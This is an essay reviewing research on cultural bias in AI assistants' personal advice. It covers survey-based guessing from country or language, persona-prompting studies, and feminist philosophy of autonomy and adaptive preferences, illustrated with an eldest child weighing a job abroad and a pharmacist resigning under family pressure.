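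Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time. For example, they could train one copy of a model on ratings from people in Lagos and another on ratings from people in Los Angeles, then compare the advice. They could also test a model before and after it is trained on ratings. If it favoured the job abroad before that training, the ratings could not have created the preference.

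A simpler cause may be the form of the conversation. The eldest child writes alone, so the assistant has her account but not her mother's. A model trained to help the person asking will give advice from that person's point of view, whatever its training text contained. If the form matters, a message she and her parents wrote together should get different advice from one she wrote alone.

### Two versions of the same decision

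None of these studies shows how often an assistant challenges a decision someone has already made. The audit tested advice on what to do, and CCD-Bench tested which recommendation models chose. Researchers could study such challenges by giving models the two versions of the eldest child's decision, which would differ only in whether she has decided to stay or go. In both, she would ask for help with the next step, such as writing to the employer, so that any challenge would be unprompted.

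The researchers would count how often the model challenged each decision and what it appealed to. The replies in the table are invented examples.

| Type of reply | If she has decided to stay | If she has decided to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes an aim to her | "Your career is what you really care about." | "Your family is what you really care about." |
| Appeals to a general value | "Everyone should follow their ambitions." | "Children should look after their parents." |
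| Raises a fact | "The employer may let you start next year." | "The contract pays for only one flight home a year." |
| Asks about her priorities | "Would you regret missing this job?" | "Would you regret missing these years with them?" |
| Does not challenge her | Writes the letter turning down the job | Writes the letter accepting it |

Suppose a model attributed a career aim to her in 30 of 100 replies when she had decided to stay, and a family aim in 5 of 100 when she had decided to go. That would suggest that the model guesses career aims by default, because she had given no more evidence for one aim than for the other. The opposite result would suggest a default guess of family aims. The totals for all challenges would be less informative, because a model might challenge her decision to stay mainly for factual reasons.

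Some of those reasons would be fair. An employer may fill the job within a week, while someone who moves abroad can usually come home. A careful adviser might therefore question a refusal more often, even with no view about careers. Researchers could check this by adding versions in which the job stays open for two years but her father has only months to live. If a model is responding to whether a choice can be undone, it should then question her leaving more often.

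They should also vary how much she reveals about her priorities. She could say in one pair of messages that she puts her parents first, and in another that she puts her work first. If the model still told the woman who puts her parents first that she really cared about her career, it would be contradicting her rather than guessing at something she hadn't said. Other versions could replace the job with a convent, or her parents with a village that needs a teacher, since a model that treats careers and families evenly may still underrate faith or community.

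If a model attributed an aim in about 30 per cent of replies, a difference of less than roughly 13 percentage points between two sets of 100 replies could easily be due to chance. Repeating one message thousands of times would reduce that problem, but would show only how the model responds to that message. It would be better to use many messages, written by people in different countries who have faced such a decision.

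People from those countries should also classify the replies, after reading what the eldest child wrote. A reader in Chennai may take "Have you thought about what you want?" as a reproach, while a reader in Chicago may think it an innocent question. The researchers should report such disagreements instead of reporting only an average.

Equal counts would not be enough to show that a model responds well. A model could produce them by telling both women, equally often and without evidence, what they really care about. It could also produce them by never challenging anyone, which would not help an eldest child who had forgotten a promise she made to her parents.

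## Can an assistant infer a user's aims from country or language?

If assistants give individualist advice by default, one remedy would be to adjust it to the user's background, using clues such as her country or the language she writes in. That helps only if the clues provide reliable information about what she wants.

### How often would a guess from country be wrong?

Suppose an assistant knows only the eldest child's country and has to guess whether she would agree strongly that making her parents proud is one of her main goals. Its best guess is the more common answer in that country, which will be wrong for everyone who gave the other answer. The table applies this rule to the survey's raw counts, treating people with no opinion as not agreeing strongly.

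| | Agree strongly (%) | Best guess | Wrong about (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 84.0 | Agrees strongly | 16 |
| Nigeria | 78.2 | Agrees strongly | 22 |
| Cyprus | 54.4 | Agrees strongly | 46 |
| Türkiye | 49.9 | Does not | 50 |
| United States | 29.7 | Does not | 30 |
| Japan | 5.3 | Does not | 5 |

The error depends on how divided a country is. In Türkiye, 1,206 of the World Values Survey's 2,415 respondents agreed strongly, so an assistant guessing from country alone whether someone did would be right only about half the time. Guessing is easier in Egypt and Japan because each had a clear majority answer, although the two majorities gave opposite answers.

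Knowing a user's country can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on which countries the users come from. If equal numbers came from Egypt, Nigeria, the United States and Japan, an assistant that made the same guess about everyone would be wrong at least 49 per cent of the time. Knowing their countries would cut this to 18 per cent. With equal numbers of Turks and Cypriots, the assistant would be wrong about 48 per cent of the time whether or not it knew their countries.

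The error also depends on what the assistant has to guess. If it has to guess only whether she agrees at all, "yes" is the best guess in all six countries, so knowing her country doesn't change the guess. That guess would be wrong for fewer than 1 per cent of Egyptians but 42 per cent of Japanese people, whose answers were the easiest to guess before.

People who ask for advice may also differ from people who answer surveys. If the 16 per cent of Egyptians who don't agree strongly were three times as likely as the others to ask an assistant about leaving home, they would make up 36 per cent of the Egyptians who ask.

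Even if an assistant correctly guesses a user's survey answer from her country, it still doesn't know whether she would put her parents before her other aims. A guess that every Egyptian agrees strongly would be right for 84 per cent of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of those who agree strongly would put their parents before a job abroad, and that none of the others would. An assistant that told every Egyptian user that her parents came first would then be right about 42 per cent of them and wrong about 58 per cent.

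### Does the language of the question matter?

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. Each model answered each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025). Both models gave more interdependent answers in Chinese. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes one task in which the models picked pictures of overlapping circles, much like those Markus and Kitayama drew, to represent relationships with family, friends and colleagues.

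The researchers also asked GPT to help an insurance company choose between two slogans. One began "Your future, your peace of mind", and the other "Your family's future, your promise". GPT tended to recommend the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the individual one when asked in English. This may have been good marketing advice, since a company that asks in Chinese probably sells to Chinese speakers. But the result doesn't show that GPT would tell a woman who wrote in Chinese that her family mattered more to her than her career.

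When the researchers told the models, in English, to take the role of a Chinese person, their answers became more like the ones they had given in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to reproduce the language effect with eight newer models. They used 30 to 60 items in each main experiment, compared with 4 to 12 per task in Lu and colleagues' study. They found no consistent effect. Some models were sensitive to language on some tasks, but only ERNIE was sensitive to it on the picture task.

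Sun and Wang had to write new items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and some of the new items test the original claim poorly. The example they give for social orientation asks how likely two people in conflict are to get on better with time, which has little to do with putting a group before oneself. In another experiment, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. The original effect may be fragile, but this replication doesn't settle whether it is.

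### Telling the model which country

A more direct method is to name a country in the prompt, which Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) called *cultural prompting* in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. In the updated version of the study, they asked five OpenAI GPT models released between 2020 and 2024 ten survey questions. Each model answered first as "an average human being", then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The researchers placed the answers on a map of the world's values and measured their distance from each country's real position.

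When no country was named, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three most recent models to answer like someone from a particular country or territory brought their answers closer to the ones people there gave for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories. For GPT-4o, this reduced the distance between its answers and Jordan's from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

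These models are now old. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They compared four ways of asking. The table shows how much closer each brought the answers to those of people in the country, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

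| | Local language only | "I am from …" | "Answer as if you are from …" | "How do you think someone from … would answer?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Language alone hardly helped, consistent with the small language effects in the ten-country audit. Asking for a prediction usually worked best, but even that closed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because each model gave one answer, while people within a country give different answers. If a yes-or-no question splits a country evenly, for example, either answer leaves a gap of 0.5.

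The models improved most on religion, such as the importance of God, and did worst on trust in institutions and on democracy. They improved more for Jordan, Egypt and India than for Britain, Canada or the United States. The models seem to capture large, well-known differences between countries, but few subtler ones.

GPT-5.4 was much better at predicting a country's answers than at adapting to a user who said she came from that country. That may be reasonable, since the question still asked for the model's own view, and a user's nationality is no reason to change that view. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how far a model should adapt. A model helping the eldest child can use its prediction of what most people in her country would say as background, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as her answer.

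### Can these measurements be trusted?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the words should not affect the answers, but it often shifted them by more than the typical difference between countries.

Khan and colleagues also asked models to judge pairs of cover letters, one individualist in tone and the other collectivist. The models' preferences changed depending on whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, so a preference measured in one role may not carry over to another. The researchers think the role should make no difference, but that is debatable, since a manager may want a team player while a coach wants the applicant to stand out.

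When the researchers made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in one country and saving lives in another, it appeared to value some nationalities more. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. Forcing a model to choose between the eldest child's job and her parents could likewise produce a ranking that it would never have given unprompted.

Naming a country didn't make the models' answers reliable either. On average, their distance from the country's real answers was about two or six times the distance between different countries' real answers, depending on the method. Tao and colleagues got much better results, possibly because they used only ten questions and averaged over ten wordings of the prompt.

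Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such evaluations are worthless, and newer models may answer more consistently. But the smallest numbers in Wedgwood and colleagues' table deserve little weight. Their 21,008 responses include only one for each combination of question, country, model and way of asking, so a difference of 0.01 could easily come from the wording.

### When a user states her background

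All these studies compare models with whole countries. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compared them with 1,000 individual respondents to the World Values Survey. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions, first with no information about the person and then with a profile of details such as age, education, occupation and continent. With the profile, five of the seven models gave answers closer to the person's own.

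The researchers then checked whether the model's answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Another group member's answers would be closer to the centre for about 50 per cent of people. Given the profile, GPT-5.1 gave answers closer to the centre for 81 per cent of people, and Qwen2.5-72B did so for 83 per cent. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, though some of it follows from having so little information. When an assistant knows only someone's group, the centre of the group is usually the safest guess, as "agrees strongly" is for an Egyptian.

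They also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments. GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32 per cent, but its answers became less accurate. Their correlation with the person's own answers was .61 with the profile, .54 after the career conversation and .58 with no information. Only three of the seven models did better after the career conversation than with no information. An AI system had written the conversations from the respondents' profiles, so they could reveal little about a person's real opinions. In 80 real conversations from another dataset, the answers of three of four models also moved away from the group's centre, but the researchers did not measure whether they moved closer to the person's own.

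An assistant that avoids the stereotype can therefore still misjudge her.

### Norms that users only imply

Users rarely write out a profile, but they reveal details about themselves in passing. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up such hints when they give health advice.

Researchers created 60 fictional users, ten for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. They randomly chose which of the culture's values each user held, then used those values to determine which norms the user would follow, avoid or be neutral about. One Nepali user might leave medical decisions to her elders, while another might insist on making her own. A model that predicted these norms from culture alone would be wrong about many of the users.

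GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 earlier conversations between each user and an assistant. The users never said where they were from, but a greeting such as "Namaste" could remain. They mentioned some norms directly and revealed others through their manner. After these conversations, each user asked 52 real questions taken from health forums, which gave 3,120 combinations of user and question. GPT-5.2 scored each reply against a checklist of ways to respect the user's norms. The table shows the percentage of norms that GPT-5.2 judged its own replies to have accommodated.

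| Information in the prompt | Norms the user follows | Norms the user avoids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The health question only | 3.5 | 47.3 |
| The question and the earlier conversations | 6.5 | 51.7 |
| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| A list of the user's norms | 22.2 | 50.9 |

GPT-5.2 seems much better with users who avoid their culture's norms, largely because advice that leaves out a norm suits them by default. For example, advice that never mentions elders suits someone who doesn't want them involved. The model scored 47.3 per cent with these users without seeing any conversations. Adding the conversations raised its score by only about four points for norms that users avoided and three for norms they followed. The other models also did poorly with the conversations, accommodating between 2.6 and 6.2 per cent of the norms that users followed.

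Even when given a list of the norms, no model accommodated more than 27 per cent of those the user followed, so missed hints don't fully explain these low scores. Some replies may have ignored the user, but the checklist may also have been too strict, since a good answer about a rash need not mention who makes decisions in the family. The researchers had chosen questions that seemed relevant to nearly all the norms, but they relied on GPT-5.2 for that judgement too.

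The scoring is also rather uncertain. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-5.2 agreed with one human annotator 64 per cent of the time and with the other 62 per cent, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 per cent. The paper is unclear about which models it tested, because its description includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet but its results include DeepSeek-R1 instead. The benchmark gives good reason to doubt that assistants pick up implied norms, though its exact percentages are less dependable. It tests whether advice fits a user's customs, which is easier than finding out what she would give up for them.

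### Users who do not fit their group

The eldest child might write to an assistant in English because she uses it at work. Tao and colleagues point out that many people need English professionally but want to express their own culture's values. English-speaking countries also differ widely. Nigerians were more than three times as likely as Australians to strongly agree with the survey's statement about making their parents proud. Chinese is a slightly better clue, but people in Taiwan were still more than twice as likely as people in Macau to strongly agree.

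A bilingual woman may discuss contracts in English and her mother in Korean. If the assistant's idea of her priorities changes when she switches languages, that idea is wrong in at least one language. She could check for this by asking the same question in both.

Other clues create similar problems. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different signals of the same identity change models' behaviour in different ways, with dialect differing most from the rest. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that models did not seem to connect a user's name or earlier conversations with the identity she could have stated directly. A migrant could therefore get different advice depending on whether she signs her name or mentions where she was born.

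A country label is also ambiguous for migrants. Tao and colleagues' prompt described someone born and living in the same country, but a woman who says "I'm from Egypt" may have left at age four, or last year to escape an arranged marriage. Migrants also don't simply exchange one country's values for another's, as the Los Angeles survey of older patients' views found among Mexican Americans who used more English.

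Some people mention their background because they disagree with it. If the eldest child writes, "I'm from a traditional family and they expect me to stay", she may be describing pressure she wants to resist. An assistant that takes this as a sign of her own values will side with her relatives. She might also name her country only because she needs help with a visa. The ten-country audit gives some reason for concern, since adding only a country label to a message made the advice less individualist.

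CCBench suggests that attempts to make assistants more culturally sensitive could harm users who avoid some cultural norms. When DeepSeek-R1 received a list of each user's norms instead of the earlier conversations, it accommodated 24 per cent of the norms that users followed, up from 4, but only 28 per cent of those they avoided, down from 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Llama model showed the same pattern. The models may have treated any mention of a custom as a reason to recommend it, even though the list identified the norms each user avoided.

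### When to assume and when to ask

An assistant can reasonably rely on a user's country for facts that depend on it. If she and her parents live in the Netherlands, Dutch rules on home care apply to her parents whatever she values. The assistant can also reply in the language she used and give prices in the local currency. These assumptions are usually right, and she will notice and correct them if they aren't.

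Her priorities are different because the error rates are high and mistakes are harder to notice. Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much worse a mistake would be than the nuisance of a question. If a guess has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would be more than about six times as bad as the nuisance. At 5 per cent, it would have to be about twenty times as bad. Bad advice about leaving one's parents could easily be that harmful, but an overly formal greeting would not meet even the lower threshold.

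Group information can still help the assistant decide what to ask about. If many people in her country make such decisions with their parents, it makes sense to ask whether she does. But the assistant should ask users from other countries too, as doctors should ask all their patients. If it asked only Nigerians about their parents and only Americans about their careers, it would still be guessing people's aims from their nationality.

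Anything she has said about her priorities should count for more than her country or language. If she has said that she and her brother have agreed how to look after their parents, the assistant doesn't need to ask whether her culture expects her to stay. It also doesn't need to ask when the answer would make no difference, for example if she only wants the employer's letter translated. If she wants advice but doesn't want to answer questions, it can describe what would follow if her parents' care came first and what would follow if the job did, so she can see which applies to her.

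## When does a wrong guess turn internal critique into external critique?

An assistant that only describes what would follow from each choice doesn't need to know which the eldest child cares about more. An assistant that challenges her decision by appealing to her deeper aim does need to know. Its guess can turn an internal critique into an external one in five steps:

1. A challenge to her goal is an internal critique only if it rests on an aim that she holds and ranks above the goal.
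2. An assistant often doesn't know which aims a user holds or how she ranks them.
3. If it still tells her that her goal conflicts with her deeper aim, it has to rely on a default guess.
4. If the guess is wrong, she receives an external critique that the assistant has presented as her own view.
5. If the assistant makes the same guess about everyone, and the guess fits one population better than another, people in the population it fits less well will receive such critiques more often.

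Steps 1 and 4 follow from the definitions, which draw heavily on Williams's account of internal reasons. The other steps depend on how assistants behave and who uses them.

### Testing the steps

Suppose the eldest child has decided to stay with her parents, and the assistant objects that her career matters more to her. If she has only worked for the pay, she doesn't hold that aim at all, and the argument applies without changes. She will probably notice the mistake and correct it.

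She is less likely to notice the wrong guess if she would love the job but puts her parents first, because the objection starts from something true. The word "ranks" in step 1 covers this case, but the requirement is a little too strict, because several aims can together outweigh a goal even if none does alone. By staying, she might lose the salary, the training and the chance to live near her closest friend. An adviser who adds these up, giving each the weight she gives it, is still offering an internal critique.

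The assistant can also misunderstand a word she uses. If she says that success comes first, meaning that the household has cleared its debts, the assistant may think she means her career and argue for a promotion. Step 2 therefore has to cover what she means by her aims as well as how she ranks them.

If she and her parents made the decision together, she may have no private ranking for the assistant to get right. The assistant could correctly say that she would prefer the job if she had only herself to consider, but it would not be criticising the family's decision by the family's standards. Step 1 should therefore refer to the aims of the person or people who hold the goal.

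Step 5 needs a larger correction, because a person's decision is itself some evidence of her priorities. The invented figures below are for 100 eldest children in each of two countries, all with the same job offer.

| | Country where most leave | Country where most stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put their parents first, and stay | 20 | 60 |
| Put their careers first, but stay under pressure | 5 | 30 |
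| Put their careers first, and leave | 75 | 10 |
| Total who stay | 25 | 90 |

An assistant that told everyone who stayed "Your career is what you really care about" would be wrong about 20 of the 25 in the country where most leave, or 80 per cent. In the country where most stay, it would be wrong about 60 of the 90, or 67 per cent. The guess is less accurate for the second country's population as a whole, but slightly more accurate for those who stay, because so many of them are under pressure. The assistant would still tell three times as many people there something false about themselves.

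The conclusion can therefore be true of the number of people affected but not of the share of challenges that are wrong, so researchers would need to measure both. This complication doesn't arise when people ask for advice before deciding, as in the ten-country audit.

### When she comes to agree

Suppose the eldest child denies that her career comes first, but after a week's thought decides that the assistant was right. Her agreement alone doesn't show whether she had ranked her career first all along or the conversation changed her ranking.

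The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes John Christman's test of whether a desire is a person's own. The desire is hers if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Christman counts her as alienated if she would judge the desire badly or feel bad about it. Theories that consider only her present state of mind have trouble with a hypnotist who gives her both a desire and wholehearted approval of it. Christman's test can handle that case, because she would presumably be appalled to learn about the hypnotist.

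The eldest child could apply the test by imagining that the assistant says the same thing to everyone who decides to stay. If she is still glad that it said this to her, she can reasonably regard the new ranking as hers. If she feels manipulated, she has a reason to reconsider the ranking.

Passing the test would not make the assistant's original claim true. The assistant told her that she already put her career first. If she didn't, it was wrong about her, and what it made was an external critique, which she accepted. People often change their minds this way, and there is nothing wrong with that, but the assistant should have said that her career ought to come first.

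The test is less reliable for deep influences. Paul Benson objects that someone who absorbed a norm thoroughly while growing up might not have resisted it even if she had noticed it taking hold. The same could be true of someone who has discussed every decision with the same assistant for years. Marilyn Friedman, another philosopher of autonomy, allows for half-hearted commitment, so "I suppose you're right" at the end of a long conversation is weak evidence. An adviser could ask again a month later.

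### A duty accepted under pressure

An assistant that tries hard not to contradict people's duties may fail users who have accepted a duty under pressure. Jeripity Venkata's audit includes a woman whose husband wants her to give up work. He says a wife who works creates tension, and both families support him. But she says she wants to keep her job, so she hasn't accepted the duty.

The objection concerns a different woman. Suppose a pharmacist in the same position has decided to resign because everyone at home thinks it best, and she asks an assistant to help with the letter. By writing it, the assistant may be respecting her priorities, or it may be helping her family take away her income.

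Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when someone has fitted it to poor options. Jon Elster's classic example is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes two Indian women whose preferences seem adaptive. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband because she thought abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma accepted less pay than men for heavier work at a brick kiln, and supported the children while her husband spent his earnings on himself.

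Nussbaum starts from an independent argument about what everyone should be able to do and be, and gives people's desires a smaller, supporting role. She rejects counting all existing preferences equally, because governments would then have no grounds for changing Jayamma's wages, which Jayamma doesn't object to. She also rejects ignoring preferences and relying only on a theory of what is good, because that would show too little respect for what people have learned from experience.

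She also describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until the subject came up in a government programme. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity, and would not have chosen to go back to their old lives. This is good evidence that they are better off, but "she wouldn't go back" is a poor general test, because people get used to many things. A pharmacist who had resigned and settled into life at home might not choose to return to work either.

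Nussbaum is writing about the principles behind a country's constitution, not about advising one woman. A constitution can guarantee women the opportunity to work without implying that every woman wants to. But Nussbaum observes that feminists who criticise people's desires typically support their criticism with claims about what women really want. An adviser who tells the pharmacist what she really wants needs evidence about her. If he instead says that every woman should have her own income, he can defend that view regardless of what the pharmacist wants.

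### Giving up some things and insisting on others

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses a book in which the philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences differently. For Khader, such a preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing and was formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing. The person might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and her conditions improved. The definition doesn't require her to be irrational or unaware of what she is doing.

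Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy or fail to want what is good for them. They usually fail to want some good things while insisting on others. The pharmacist might give up her salary without protest but refuse to close her own bank account or let her professional registration lapse. An adviser who had decided she could not think for herself would miss this, though noticing it could help the adviser protect the things she already insists on.

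Outsiders, according to Khader, make three characteristic mistakes:

- They take the best of some bad options for what a person would want if she had better ones. The pharmacist may be resigning because the nearest nursery closes at three.
- They see someone give up one good thing to protect another and conclude that she doesn't value what she gave up. She may be leaving work so that her husband will agree to let her mother live with them.
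- They treat an unfamiliar way of life as a deprived one. She may think that running a large household is a good life.

The reviewer finds these mistakes illuminating but disagrees with Khader on two points. If a woman makes a sensible choice from bad options, the reviewer sees nothing wrong with her preference, and so no reason to call it adaptive. The reviewer also objects that Khader infers that people are autonomous from the harm done by calling them non-autonomous. The objection is fair, because an unpleasant or unhelpful description can still be true.

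In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) defends this way of reasoning. Feminists' intuitions about autonomy under oppression conflict, so she thinks they should choose a conception of autonomy by considering the effects of using it. One of the concept's main uses is to limit paternalism, since we usually defer to people about their own lives because we think they can make their own decisions. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show whether pressure has affected the pharmacist's judgement.

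In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader gives the example of a teenage girl who leaves school to marry because there are no decent jobs for girls who finish. If onlookers decide that she isn't autonomous, they have little reason to find out why she is leaving. Khader thinks people assume by default that anyone who follows a tradition hasn't reflected enough. The pharmacist would probably face less of this suspicion if she were resigning to sail round the world.

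### Bargains with custom

The philosopher Uma Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, argues that outsiders tend to imagine a woman in another culture as either a "prisoner of patriarchy", who obeys custom only because others force her to, or a "dupe of patriarchy", who believes in all of it. Narayan finds that neither description fits the women of the Pirzada, a Sufi Muslim community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public.

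Many of these women complain that the veil is hot and makes them trip into drains, and that seclusion has limited their education. But many also regard the veil as part of who they are, and they care about their reputations and the approval of their elders. Some find the veil useful because a woman can tell her husband she is going to the bazaar, go to the cinema instead, and pass him in the street unrecognised. Khader adds that the women rely partly on income from a shrine, whose appeal depends on their visible purity.

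Narayan describes such compliance as bargaining with patriarchy. A woman chooses a bundle of things, only some of which she wants, because she lacks the power to separate them. The pharmacist's bundle might include her husband's goodwill, her mother-in-law's company and an end to night shifts, along with the loss of a job she likes. An adviser who asks "Do you want to resign?" is asking about the whole bundle. The adviser would learn more by asking which parts she wants, and might then suggest unpaid leave or a part-time job without nights.

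Cultures are also open to outside influences and contain disagreement. Volpp, in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, criticises the assumption that minority women are victims of their cultures, partly because it hides the other forces that affect their lives. The pharmacist's employer and the price of childcare may have influenced her as much as any custom. People who share her culture may also disagree about her decision, with one aunt calling it proper and another a waste. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* makes a similar point about women in the developing world, some of whom hold liberal values while others defend non-liberal religious ones.

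An assistant also can't work out from a few personal details whether someone is under pressure. Vaz, Alkire and colleagues (2019) measured the autonomy of men and women in rural Bangladesh with a score based on their reasons for acting, like the one self-determination theorists use. In this exploratory analysis, none of age, education or income was a suitable substitute for measuring autonomy directly.

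Narayan proposes a deliberately undemanding standard of autonomy. A choice meets it if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and nobody has literally coerced her. It can still do so even if she faces strong social pressure and has only one morally acceptable option. But Narayan designed this standard to limit government actions such as forcing women to unveil. If the pharmacist's decision meets it, the state should not stop her from resigning. A friend can still ask whether she is happy with her decision, because asking her needs far less justification than forbidding her to resign.

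### Autonomy within relationships

Feminist philosophers have also tried to explain how pressure can damage autonomy without treating every attachment as pressure. In 2000, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar surveyed feminist criticisms of autonomy and argued that feminists needed to rethink it. The resulting accounts of *relational autonomy* start from the fact that relationships and social conditions shape people. Like self-determination theory, they don't equate autonomy with self-sufficiency. A person learns to think for herself partly from those who care for her, and other people can also damage that ability. So the pharmacist's love for her husband isn't evidence that she lacks autonomy, but his contempt for her opinions might reduce it.

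Philosophers who agree on this much may still disagree about her decision. The table applies four accounts from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to her decision.

| Philosopher | What would make her decision to resign autonomous |
| --- | --- |
| Marilyn Friedman | She has reflected on it and endorses it, though a choice of subservience is less autonomous than a rejection of it |
| Andrea Westlund | She is prepared to answer other people's criticisms of it, even if they don't convince her |
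| Thomas Hill | She treats herself as her husband's moral equal in making it |
| Marina Oshana | She keeps real control over the most important matters in her life |

An assistant can't settle this disagreement, and a short message rarely provides enough information to apply any of the four accounts. Westlund's may be the easiest to use in conversation, because the assistant can see whether the pharmacist responds to a challenge with reasons. But someone who has completely accepted an unfair norm may defend it fluently.

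Khader objects to accounts like Oshana's, which make good social conditions part of what autonomy is. These accounts imply that people in the worst conditions are the least autonomous, which makes it easier for others to justify overriding their choices. An adviser can agree that the pharmacist has unfairly few options and still treat the choice as hers.

He should also consider what happens to people when others keep telling them they don't know their own minds. Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as an illness. She trusts him and gradually loses confidence in her own judgement, although her ability to reason is intact. An assistant that told the pharmacist she didn't really want what she said she wanted could have a similar but milder effect, particularly if she considered it an expert.

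### Open and disguised disagreement

Suppose the assistant says, "I don't think a husband should expect his wife to give up work." This is an external critique if the pharmacist doesn't share that value, but it may still be a good one. Khader thinks feminists should criticise oppression, and objects only when, in doing so, they stigmatise oppressed people or deny their authority over their own lives. *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power* also rejects the idea that respecting women's agency means giving up moral criticism.

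If the assistant tells the pharmacist instead that deep down she wants to keep working, it may be making the same objection but attributing it to her. She could answer an open objection by arguing about marriage or by saying that she sees it differently. Here she has to defend her knowledge of herself, and any hesitation may look like proof that the assistant was right. She also can't discount the opinion as somebody else's, because she doesn't know that it is.

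A critic can present their own opinion as the other person's aim without meaning to, since people sincerely see their own values in strangers. This is a fault even when the opinion is correct. The pharmacist might be much better off with her own income, but that doesn't mean she cares about it most. An assistant could make the opposite mistake by telling the woman in the audit, who wants to keep her job, that she really wants a peaceful home.

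Rahman and Salam conclude from their tests that advice about a family dispute should be "good for their values", meaning the values of the people asking. This is sensible when the dispute has several reasonable solutions. As a rule for all advice, it would leave an assistant with little to say to someone who thought a wife has to put up with abuse, as Vasanti did in the years before she left.

Rahman and Salam also report that the models appealed to gender equality less than 3 per cent of the time when they explained their choices. The models chose from prepared answers, so this doesn't show what they would say to the pharmacist. But if an assistant objects to her resignation because it seems unfair to women, it should give that as its reason.

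### Four replies to the same message

Suppose the pharmacist writes, "I've decided to leave my job. My husband and both our families think it's best. Can you help me with the letter?" An assistant could assume she puts self-fulfilment first, assume she puts duty first, ask which matters more to her, or openly disagree.

| Approach | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Assume self-fulfilment | "You worked for years to get here. Deep down, you don't want to give this up." |
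| Assume duty | "You put your family first, which is admirable. Here is the letter." |
| Ask for the ranking | "Here is the letter. If everyone at home were happy either way, would you still leave?" |
| Disagree openly | "Here is the letter. I don't think a husband should expect this of his wife, but you may see it differently." |

If the assistant assumes that self-fulfilment is her deeper aim, she might answer, "I've hated the night shifts since I started." The assistant has then misjudged her, and she may not tell it much more. She might instead reply that she cried when she told her manager. That could mean the assistant was right and she needed someone to say so, or that she loves her job and still puts her marriage first.

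The reply that treats duty as her deeper aim is pleasant and gives her what she asked for, so she is less likely to object to it. But she may have mentioned the families because she hoped somebody would ask about them. Once the assistant has praised her for putting them first, she will find it harder to say she doesn't want to go. The assistant could avoid this by leaving out the praise, but the letter alone would still not help her raise the subject.

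Asking for her ranking lets her correct the assistant, but the question can also lead her, just as offering patients the truth can itself tell them something. Asking what she would want "if everyone at home were happy either way" assumes she must set aside her relatives' wishes to find out what she wants, but she may think pleasing them is a good reason to resign. "How would your husband feel if you stayed?" leads her in the other direction. Even "Are you sure?" suggests that she should doubt her answer.

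Diana Meyers, who writes about the skills that autonomy requires, describes an education programme on female genital cutting that invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. The exercise may have shown them that their religion did not require the practice, and it did not tell them what they really wanted. But whoever chose the lives could still influence their conclusions.

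An assistant has the same kind of influence when it chooses a question. It could ask the pharmacist what she would miss about work and what she would be glad to leave behind, which invites reasons on both sides. It should ask the same of a man who is resigning to please his wife. No wording is completely neutral, and each extra question takes time from someone who only wanted a letter.

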